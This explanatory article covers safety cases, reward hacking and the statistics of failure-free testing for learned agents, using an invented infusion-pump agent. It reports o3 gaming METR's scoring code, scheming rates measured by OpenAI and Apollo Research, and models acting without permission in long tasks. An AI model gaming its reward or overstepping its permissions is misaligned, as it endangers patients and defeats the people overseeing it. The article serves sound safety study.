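# Probabilistic and guaranteed safety for learned agents

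## Learned agents, reward hacking and safety cases

Probabilistic safety and guaranteed safety are two ways to support the claim that a machine is safe enough to use. A probabilistic claim estimates how often the machine fails, usually from tests. A guarantee rests on a mathematical proof that a stated property holds in every case covered by a stated model of the machine and its surroundings. Both are harder to obtain for agents that learn from reward. Nobody writes down the rules such an agent acts on, so engineers have no design document to check its behaviour against, and the agent may learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

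### How reward shapes an agent

An agent is a system that chooses actions in sequence. A learned agent chooses them using a policy, a rule acquired in training that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one complete attempt at a task (many papers use the term "rollout"). The reward is the score the training software gives to what the agent did.

In an invented example, a hospital group uses a learned agent to run its infusion pumps. An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate and sounds an alarm when something goes wrong, such as a blocked line. The infusion agent sets the doses and handles the alarms. One episode is one patient's infusion from start to finish, and the agent completes 1,000,000 episodes a year, roughly 2,700 a day. Its developers wanted fewer alarms to ring unattended, so they set the reward to the number of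 alarms closed.

Reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward, works by trial and adjustment. The agent runs many episodes, software scores them, and an algorithm alters the policy's internal numbers so that the actions in high-scoring episodes become more probable. A toy version shows the mechanism. Suppose the agent has only two responses to an alarm, treating the cause or merely silencing the sound, and silences with probability p. A single adjustable number θ controls p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If silencing brings an average reward of S and treating brings T, the overall average is pS + (1 − p)T. Each training step moves θ in proportion to the slope of that average, which is

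p(1 − p)(S − T).

This expression has no term for patients or for the purpose of alarms. If silencing earns more reward, p goes up. It does earn more in the invented hospital, because a blocked line that nobody clears sets off the alarm again, and the agent closes it again for another point. The factor p(1 − p) makes the speed of the change depend on how often the agent already silences alarms. The change is about 250 times slower at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5, and it stops at p = 0, since training cannot reward an action that never occurs. This model is greatly simplified, since a real policy has a vast number of adjustable values that interact. But real training also works by making behaviour more or less frequent, and it never produces a rule that the agent must obey. For an agent built on a language model, even a written instruction ("never silence an untreated alarm") is another input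 that the policy responds to with some probability.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining high measured reward while failing at what the designers intended. For the infusion agent, silencing an alarm without treating its cause is a reward hack. But silencing an alarm set off by a loose sensor on a healthy patient is not a hack, since a nurse would do the same. Because the definition depends on the designers' intention, a count of silenced alarms does not measure hacking, and someone has to find out what set off each alarm.

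METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, described a clear case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a faster version of a piece of numerical code. METR's scoring program computed the right answer, ran the model's code, compared the two results and timed the run. The code o3 wrote found the answer that the scoring program had already computed by searching that program as it ran, returned that answer, and switched off the synchronisation that the timer relied on. It was therefore scored as very fast, though it did none of the computation METR had asked for. METR saw this in a test rather than during training, so the score stands in for the reward, but the gap between what is measured and what is intended is the same.

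### Tendencies are frequencies

METR also found that o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, but in under 1 per cent on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. A likely reason is that the model could read the scoring code in RE-Bench.

A learned tendency is how often a trained agent behaves in a given way over a stated set of situations. It is the average probability of the behaviour across the kinds of situation, weighted by each kind's share of the total. The result depends heavily on these shares, so a tendency has no value until someone specifies the situations and their shares. For example, an evaluator who drew half the tasks from each of METR's two sets would report a cheating rate of about 15 per cent, while one who drew nine in ten from HCAST would report less than 4 per cent, and neither would have made a mistake.

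Developers already report tendencies in this form. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not give it. Training the models to reason about safety rules before acting cut the rate from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The paper treats the drop as risk reduction and the remaining rate as residual risk, which the developer may choose to accept. Whether anyone should accept it depends on the use. An infusion agent that ran a million episodes a year and hacked its reward in 1 per cent of them would do so 10,000 times.

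Test sets can leave out situations that agents meet in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, during which staff saw failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access. The concern was the model's tendency to take unwanted actions without permission in pursuit of the user's goal, which is not reward hacking. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long episodes. Part of the remedy was to train that skill, which produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. Episode length is also part of the situation, and a test set of short tasks leaves it out. This is a company's account of its own product, but its admission that its tests had missed something is hardly self-serving.

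### Safety cases

Anyone who wants to deploy a learned agent in a hospital has to use evidence of this kind to decide whether it is safe enough. Dangerous industries make such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into objectives (what "safe enough" requires), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope in which these hold. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the argument has to explain why the results are sufficient. Test results or a checklist of good practice alone are therefore not a safety case.

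*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through a case for an ordinary insulin pump. The top claim is that the "infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", and the next step defines nearly every word of it. "Infusion pump" means the device described in a particular design document. "Routine use" means use as described in the user's guide and the treatment guidelines. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a standard of British safety law. The argument then splits into branches for blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. A case for the invented infusion agent would need the same structure and at least one more branch, for the alarm that goes quiet while its cause persists.

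Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965, eight years after the fire at the Windscale reactor, according to *Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021). The Nuclear Installations Act of that year requires every nuclear plant to hold a licence, and one of the standard licence conditions requires the operator to have an adequate safety case and keep it up to date (Wilkinson, *Safety Cases*, 2002). Guidance from ONR, the British nuclear regulator, still ties this duty to licence conditions under the 1965 Act, including one for periodic review. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. After a large number of reported incidents with infusion pumps, the United States Food and Drug Administration recommended safety cases to the pumps' makers, in draft guidance in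 2010 and final guidance in 2014.

Regulators who ask for safety cases set a goal and let the operator choose and justify the means. Sujan and Habli note that detailed rules suit well-understood technology but quickly go out of date where the technology changes fast. This flexibility is much of the appeal of safety cases for AI developers, who have no settled rules to comply with. Buhl and colleagues add that writing the argument out exposes its weak points to both the developer and outside reviewers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. To tell when there is enough evidence for a decision, somebody needs an argument that connects the two. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it gathered, among other things, "more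 evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

A bad safety case can do harm. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that it left 40 per cent of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one. He also recalled that few of the people who flew or serviced the aircraft knew it existed, and he called the result "paper safety". Hawkins attributes part of the problem to confirmation bias. A team that sets out to show that a system is safe collects evidence that supports that conclusion.

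There is also no firm evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan and Habli found nothing conclusive, partly because such accidents are too rare for statistics to be informative, and partly because practice varies so much between industries. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this and report that practitioners mostly consider the method effective, which is weaker support than one would like. The main reason to use a safety case for a learned agent is that any decision to deploy the agent relies on an argument, and writing that argument down makes it easier to challenge.

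### From tendency to claim

Hawkins stresses that most such arguments are inductive, meaning that the evidence can make the claim probable but not certain. He uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which data support a claim through a warrant, the reason to think the data bear on the claim. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim would fail. For the infusion agent, the data might be the number of test episodes in which it silenced no untreated alarm, and the claim is that it will rarely silence one when treating patients. The warrant is that the test episodes resemble those in the hospital, and an obvious rebuttal is a ward where conditions differ from the tests.

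There are other ways to support the claim. Buhl and colleagues expect developers of current systems to argue that a system lacks the capability to do serious harm, and developers of more dangerous ones to argue that safeguards would stop the system or that it would not use the capability. The hospital can't argue that its agent lacks the capability, because an agent that handles alarms can silence them. It would have to argue either that the agent will not do so, which relies on a learned tendency, or that something prevents it, which need not rely on one.

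Feakins and colleagues are wary of relying on tests alone. They object that AI developers tend to call a system safe because they could find nothing wrong with it just before release, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. They also doubt that formal methods, the techniques for proving things about software, will work for large general-purpose neural networks. That doubt matters less where the proof does not have to cover the network. For example, a small separate program could block any command to silence an alarm until the pump's sensors show that flow has resumed, and an engineer might prove that this program never lets the command through too early. The proof would hold whatever the agent's inclinations, but it would depend heavily on the sensors.

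The central question is which claims in a safety case can rest on a tendency and which need proof. A measured frequency can support a claim about how often something happens in situations like the ones sampled. It cannot show that something never happens, however many tests are clean, and it is little help with situations that nobody sampled. Whether the hospital needs proof that an alarm is never silenced depends on the drug. A silenced alarm on a saline drip may leave a patient without fluids for an hour, while on a drug that maintains blood pressure it can kill within minutes. Before collecting either kind of evidence, the hospital has to decide how many such episodes a year it would accept.

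## Setting the target: failure rate, exposure and confidence

The invented hospital group has to start with a judgement that no calculation can supply. Suppose its board will tolerate one severe event in ten years. A severe event here is an episode in which the agent silences an untreated alarm on a drug whose interruption can kill. The board counts it whether or not a nurse happens to notice in time. At 1,000,000 episodes a year, the tolerated failure rate is

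p = 1 / (1,000,000 × 10) = 10⁻⁷ per episode,

or one episode in ten million.

"One in ten years" is an average. If failures occur independently, an agent that fails at exactly this rate has a 63 per cent chance (1 − e⁻¹) of causing at least one severe event in a decade, and a 26 per cent chance of causing two or more. A board that meant "we will probably never see one" would need a stricter target, such as a rate of about 10⁻⁸, which would hold the chance of any event in ten years to 10 per cent. The board in this example means the average, so its target stays at 10⁻⁷.

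### Three forms of claim

Engineers can write a safety target as a limit on average cost, a limit on the probability of failure, or a statement that the failure cannot happen.

The limit on average cost comes from the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a popular way to build safety limits into training. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible situations, the actions available, the probability that an action in one situation leads to another, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step, and training looks for the policy that solves

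maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d.

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, E is the average over episodes, and d is the cost budget. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later steps count for less.

A limit on mean cost does not distinguish frequent minor failures from rare severe ones. Suppose one infusion policy answers alarms slightly late for every patient, at a cost of 1 per episode. Another makes no errors for 99 patients in every 100 but leaves the hundredth without a drug that maintains blood pressure, at a cost of 100. Both have a mean cost of 1, so both satisfy a budget of 1, but over a year the second would produce 10,000 severe events. Discounting can make this worse. With γ = 0.99, a failure at the 500th step counts for less than 1 per cent of the same failure at the start. In *SPoRt*, which presents a method for training control policies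 under a safety bound, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate object more generally that many applications need an explicit limit on the probability that an episode breaks a safety rule, whereas a CMDP limits only the expected discounted cost.

A cost budget of d limits the failure rate to d/c (Markov's inequality) if costs are never negative, discounting is off and every failure costs at least c. For example, a budget of 1 with failures costing 100 allows a failure rate of up to 1 per cent. To lower that limit to 10⁻⁷, the hospital would have to cut the budget to 0.00001. It would then be hard to tell during training whether the agent was within budget, because nearly every batch of episodes would show a cost of zero. A limit on average cost suits harms that add up, such as minutes of discomfort, much better than rare disasters.

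A limit on probability addresses the disaster directly:

P(an episode ends in the failure) ≤ p, with confidence 1 − δ.

The target includes a confidence level because testers cannot observe the true failure rate and can only infer a bound on it from a finite number of episodes. In the simple version that Cloete and colleagues use, if N independent test episodes contain no failure, the failure rate is at most p with confidence 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. An agent with a failure rate above p has a probability below (1 − p)ᴺ of completing all N episodes without failing, so when that quantity is small, a run with no failures would be surprising for such an agent.

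The statement that a failure cannot happen has neither p nor δ in it. It has the form

for every episode that the model M allows under the policy, the property φ holds.

For the infusion agent, φ might be "whenever the agent silences an alarm caused by a blocked line, flow has already resumed". Temporal logic, a notation for properties that extend over time, lets an engineer write this precisely enough for software to check. The model M describes how pumps, lines and sensors behave, and the proof holds only for systems that behave as M describes. If M contains no sensor that sticks in the "flowing" position, the proof does not cover a pump with a stuck sensor. Cloete and colleagues note that methods that block unsafe actions in advance, such as shields, also generally need a model of the environment. An engineer can also put the sensor's fault rate into M and prove a limit on the probability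 of failure, but that limit depends on the fault rate being right.

### Failure rate and confidence

People often confuse the failure rate with the confidence, partly because both are probabilities and appear in the same sentence. If an agent completes 100 test episodes without failing, the formula above gives 95 per cent confidence that it fails in at most 3 per cent of episodes, but only 63 per cent confidence that it fails in at most 1 per cent. The agent's true failure rate is the same in both claims, but the same evidence gives less confidence in the stricter limit.

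"95 per cent confidence" describes the test method, not the share of episodes in which the agent is safe. If many hospitals tested many agents this way, at least 95 per cent of the bounds they obtained would be true. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent makes a lucky run of tests less likely to mislead the hospital, but it does not make patients safer. The hospital group chooses 95 per cent, which for a target of 10⁻⁷ requires about 30 million test episodes without a failure.

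The confidence level also covers less than it seems to, because δ allows only for bad luck in sampling. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its tests missed some kind of ward where the agent behaves badly, and that if so the agent would fail in one episode in 10,000 overall. That doubt alone adds 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the expected failure rate, which is fifty times the target, however good the statistics are.

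### The unit of exposure

A failure rate needs a unit, and the choice of unit can change the number by many orders of magnitude. Suppose that an infusion lasts ten hours on average and that the agent takes 1,000 actions in it, including its response to one alarm. A million infusions a year then keep about 1,140 pumps running at any moment. The hospital's target becomes:

| Unit | Tolerated severe events per unit |
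|---|---|
| One action | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One episode | 10⁻⁷ |
| One hour of infusion | 10⁻⁸ |
| One year of the whole fleet of pumps | 0.1 |

All four rows describe the same tolerated harm. A failure rate of q per action converts to a rate per episode of p = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ, where m is the number of actions in the episode. For very small q, this is nearly mq.

The action is a poor unit for a target because it depends on how the software divides up time. If the developers let the agent act twice as often, the failure rate per action can halve while the same number of patients are harmed. Hours are harder to manipulate. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that accident statistics are given per flight, per departure or per flight hour, and argues that exposure time relates best to people's lives. But an hourly average treats every hour as equally risky. If the agent mostly fails while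 a nurse is setting up the pump, ten one-hour infusions are far more dangerous than one ten-hour infusion. If it fails late, as OpenAI's models did when they lost track of instructions in long episodes, the long infusion is more dangerous. The episode is a reasonable compromise for the hospital, as long as the mix of short and long infusions stays roughly the same.

The yearly figure for the fleet is the one a board understands, but it can change even if the agent does not. If nine more hospital groups like the first bought the same agent, its rate per episode would stay at 10⁻⁷, but the expected number of severe events across all ten groups would rise from one in ten years to one a year. A target that satisfied the first group might not satisfy a regulator who looks at the whole country.

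The tolerated failure rate also depends on which episodes are counted. If only one infusion in twenty carries a drug whose interruption can kill, all severe events occur within 50,000 episodes a year, and the tolerated rate for that group is 2 × 10⁻⁶. The number of people harmed is unchanged, so this rate is no less strict. But a tester who samples from all infusions, including saline drips, has to run twenty times as many episodes to learn as much about the dangerous ones.

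### Figures in force

Civil aviation has the best-known numerical targets. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on showing that aircraft systems comply with the American regulator's rules, ties the tolerated probability of a fault to its severity. "Catastrophic" faults, which would normally destroy the aircraft or kill several people, should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The corresponding figures are 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" faults, which may seriously injure or kill a small number of people other than the crew, and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones.

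The figure of 10⁻⁹ came from British regulators' work on Concorde and the rules that followed. In the 1960s they put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and limited each to a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹. The hospital's 10⁻⁷ per episode, by contrast, covers every way in which the agent might come to silence the alarm. If the developers identified ten separate ways and divided the limit equally, each would get 10⁻⁸.

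The FAA also does not treat the number as sufficient. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. A calculation that meets 10⁻⁹ does not show compliance if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts disciplined development methods as a way to limit design errors. An aircraft maker calculates the 10⁻⁹ figure from the failure rates of parts and the way they combine, rather than flying a billion hours to demonstrate it. This method is hard to apply to a policy that has no parts with known failure rates.

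The other widely used scale is in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and it measures them differently according to how often the system has to act. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, reproduces the limits from the second edition, which dates from 2010:

| Level | Called on at most once a year: probability of dangerous failure per demand | Called on more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
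|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

That edition is still current, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a third. A draft of the third, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the lowest figures in the table as the lower limits for targets. The target for a single such system may not be below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour, because the committee considers these figures about the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

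Each pump in the example sounds hundreds of alarms a year, so the hourly column applies, and the hospital's target of 10⁻⁸ per hour is at the strict end of SIL 3. It is ten times stricter than the aviation limit for hazardous failures and ten times looser than the limit for catastrophic ones, which seems about right for an event that kills one patient at a time. Expressed per alarm, the same target is 10⁻⁷, a hundred times below the lowest value in the per-demand column, so an analyst who used that column by mistake would conclude that no electronic system could meet the target.

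King uses a real oil and gas plant to show the effect of this mistake. Operators expected the plant's pressure-relief function to act about 22 times a year, and the other safeguards would together let through one failure in 50,000. To keep explosions to one in a million years, the function could fail dangerously at most 0.05 times a year, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is SIL 1. If the analysts had treated it as a rarely used system, the target would have been 0.0023 failures per demand, which is SIL 2 and more expensive to build and maintain.

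King's explanation is that a device cannot cause more accidents than the number of times it breaks, however often it is needed. That holds for a valve, but a learned agent can fail without breaking. It responds to each alarm separately, so doubling the number of alarms roughly doubles its chances to silence one wrongly. If the hospital made its alarms more sensitive, the agent's hourly failure rate could double without any change in the agent. An hourly target for a learned agent should therefore include the assumed alarm rate.

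Applying these levels to learned agents raises a more basic difficulty. The IEC draft distinguishes random failures, such as a worn component, from systematic ones, which come from how the system was designed or built, and says the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". Developers may still claim the target figure for a safety function if they meet all the standard's requirements. A reward hack is systematic because it comes from training, but a tester can estimate how often it occurs. A measured rate inside the SIL 3 band would be useful to the hospital, but it would not make the agent a SIL 3 system. The draft also sorts software called artificial intelligence into three technology classes. It covers class I, covers class II only with extra requirements from a separate specification, and for class III applies the integrity levels only to the hardware that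 runs the software.

The hospital's board has a simple reason not to relax its target by counting on nurses: the alarm is the nurse's cue to act, and the agent has just turned it off. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also passes on industry guidance that a safety-related alarm system should be independent of the system that controls the process, unless that system is also designated as safety-related, and the infusion agent does both jobs. HSE's *Control systems* guidance assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best. If nurses caught nine silenced alarms in ten, the agent could silence ten times as many for the same harm. The FAA is more cautious and does not consider it feasible at present to put probabilities on crew errors.

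Arguments about AI systems often use no such scale. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that many of these systems have no stable ground truth, so people infer safety by comparison ("no worse than baseline") or from proxies such as expert consensus and risk scores. A comparison can yield a numerical target if somebody has measured the baseline. If nurses working without the agent silenced an untreated alarm on a critical drug in one infusion in 100,000, "no worse than nurses" would mean 10⁻⁵ per episode. That is a hundred times looser than the board's target, and the board would have to decide which of the two it meant. A capability threshold cannot replace either figure, because it determines when a developer must add safeguards, not how often those safeguards may fail. Current evaluations also report rates far from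 this range. The scheming rate that OpenAI and Apollo Research brought below 1 per cent could still be nearly 100,000 times the hospital's target.

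## How many failure-free tests are needed

The figure of 30 million clean episodes comes from the formula for a test without failures. An agent with failure rate p completes n independent episodes safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the tester wants this to be at most δ:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, so n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. At 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/0.05) is 3.0, so the tester needs about 3/p failure-free episodes. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99 per cent confidence, the tester needs about 4.6/p.

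Equivalently, n clean episodes support an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate. The hospital group would collect 30,000 episodes in eleven days, and if all were clean it could claim a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁴. An agent at that limit would cause 100 severe events a year, a thousand times what the board will tolerate. To support a bound of 10⁻⁷, the group needs 30 million clean episodes, or thirty years of its own infusions.

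A tester who follows this rule will rarely accept a bad agent but may well reject a good one. An agent that fails with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁷ per episode has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30 million episodes without a failure. An agent ten times safer has a 74 per cent chance. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, an agent would have to be about 58 times safer than the target.

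### What one failure costs

If the test contains one failure, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a result that good, one failure or none, would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 4.7/n.

Further failures raise the bound in the same way.

| Failures in the test | 95 per cent bound on the failure rate | Episodes needed to support 10⁻⁷ |
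|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78 million |

With one failure in 30 million episodes, the hospital's bound is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, so its agent misses the target. The tester has to fix the test plan in advance. Running another 17 million episodes after seeing the failure, and then using the second row, would give the agent two chances to pass. An agent exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

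Developers will usually want to correct the fault instead, which makes the statistical problem harder. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make software less reliable by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Retraining an agent may also change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault, so the cautious course is to restart the count of failure-free tests from zero.

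The calculation also assumes that episodes are independent. Suppose a simulator draws its 30 million infusions from a library of one million recorded patients, and the agent acts the same way each time it treats the same patient. The tester then has only one million independent results, and the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁶, thirty times too loose. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) addresses a related problem, in which a failure on one run changes the chance of a failure on the next. The assessor states beforehand how likely such dependence is, and the method includes that uncertainty in the result.

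### Life-critical software

Engineers encountered this limit decades ago in software that controls aircraft and other life-critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. A system failing at that rate would run for 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing, so the expected wait for the first failure when testing one copy is 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies, the wait is still 114 years, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

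The two NASA engineers also asked whether a tester could save time by extrapolating from how fast the software improved. Reliability growth models do this by fitting a curve to the failure rate as programmers find and remove bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six stages of bug removal. According to the fitted curve, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years.

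Littlewood and Strigini found similarly diminishing returns in test data from a command-and-control system, where increasing the mean time to failure less than fourfold took nearly twelve times as much testing. Testing tends to reveal frequent faults first. The remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. Developers who retrain an agent on each failure they discover will probably see the same pattern.

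Littlewood and Strigini also give the limit in a form that is easier to grasp. If an observer knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If an observer knows only that a system has run for some time without failure, the odds are even that it will run as long again without failing. The observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. By the same reasoning, a hospital that knew only that its agent had completed 30,000 episodes without a severe event would have even odds of one in the next 30,000, or within eleven days.

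Butler and Finelli allow an exception, important for learned agents, for systems that can be tested much faster than they receive inputs in use. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing a flight controller that takes ten inputs a second saves no time. At that speed, a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years to reach the same 10⁻⁹ target. Butler and Finelli call these figures optimistic, because slow systems usually need more computing per input and someone must also check whether each output was right.

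An infusion takes ten hours, but simulating one can be much faster. If a simulator runs an infusion in one second, 30 million take 347 days on one computer and about eight hours on a thousand. If the agent uses a large language model and needs a second for each of its 1,000 actions, the total is about 950 years of computing, which 10,000 parallel copies would finish in five weeks. The cause of each alarm is also known in a simulation, so software can identify the failures. Testing the hospital's target in simulation therefore takes a lot of computing but is feasible, provided that simulated infusions resemble real ones. A target a hundred times stricter would take the same 10,000 copies nearly ten years.

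### Driverless cars

Road vehicles have no such shortcut if the tests must take place on real roads. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to American drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

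That is the easiest version of the problem, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20 per cent, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really were 20 per cent safer than people, the developer would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of a statistically significant result, and 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance. If they were only 5 per cent safer, an 80 per cent chance would take 215 billion miles. Less severe harms are much easier to measure, and a developer could show that its cars match the human rate of reported injuries with 3.9 million injury-free miles. For deaths, though, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before release.

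The largest published record now comes close to their first figure. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a reduction of 95 per cent. This implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. With three failures, the table above gives a 95 per cent bound of 0.029 such crashes per million miles, about a seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21.

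This is good evidence on serious crashes, although it comes from the company itself. Waymo counts crashes from reports that it must file with the federal regulator, publishes the data and adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive. It does not correct the human figure for unreported serious crashes, which probably makes the comparison less favourable to Waymo. The benchmark covers only surface streets, and neither the Waymo data nor the human data includes much driving in snow.

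The record does not settle the question about deaths. Waymo includes them under "serious injury or worse" and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatalities alone. The 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody had died, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The mileage also combines many software releases. Waymo explains that splitting it up would leave too little data for each, and combining it is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service as a whole. But the zero-failure bound holds only if the failure rate is constant, and a combined record cannot show that the newest release is as safe as earlier releases were on average.

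Waymo also obtained nearly all of this evidence by carrying passengers. It says the crash data do not establish what is "safe enough", and it uses a safety case to decide that for each release. If the hospital also gathered its evidence in use, its test episodes would involve real patients, so it would need other grounds for starting and a staged release to limit the harm if those grounds proved wrong.

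### Starting from a prior belief

So far the tester has treated the agent as a complete unknown. Developers usually have some reason to expect a low failure rate, and Bayesian statistics lets them count it. The assessor describes the uncertain failure rate p by a probability distribution, called the prior, and the test results turn this into a new distribution, the posterior. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

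pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹.

After n episodes with k failures, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior. The update adds the failures to a and the successes to b, so the prior acts much like an earlier batch of tests. With a = b = 1, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before testing. After n clean episodes, the probability that the rate is at most p is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹, which differs from the rule of three by a single episode.

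Suppose the hospital's board accepts a Beta(1, 20,000,000) prior because of experience with earlier agents. Before anyone tests the new agent, this prior gives a probability of 1 − e⁻², or 86 per cent, that it meets the target of 10⁻⁷. Ten million clean episodes raise the figure to 95 per cent, and the prior is equivalent to the other 20 million that would otherwise be needed. If the hospital can run only 30,000 episodes, its confidence rises from 86.47 to 86.51 per cent, so nearly all of its final confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a tester who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours already.

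A good record with similar products does little to justify a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. If nothing else is known about the method, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer with five successful agents out of five could therefore claim 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Success here means that each earlier agent met a target of 10⁻⁷, and confirming that would take tens of millions of episodes for each one. The calculation also assumes that the new agent is the same kind of product as the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

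### The worst prior that fits

Another objection to the Beta prior is that it commits the board to an exact probability that the failure rate lies between, say, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸, and nobody on the board has an opinion about that. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³", an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those consistent with these beliefs. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) proposed a version for driverless cars, because earlier calculations, which found that the required mileage was infeasible, had ignored everything known before the road tests.

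The simplest case needs only a little algebra. Suppose the board is 90 per cent confident that the agent's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁸, ten times better than the target, and will say nothing more. Call this confidence θ, the stricter rate ε and the target p. The worst prior places the whole 90 per cent at exactly ε, because an even safer agent would be likelier to produce clean tests and they would count more in its favour. It places the other 10 per cent just above p, where an agent misses the target but is as hard as possible to expose. After n clean episodes, the confidence that the agent meets the target is at least

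θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

This reaches 95 per cent after 8.3 million clean episodes. The number depends strongly on θ:

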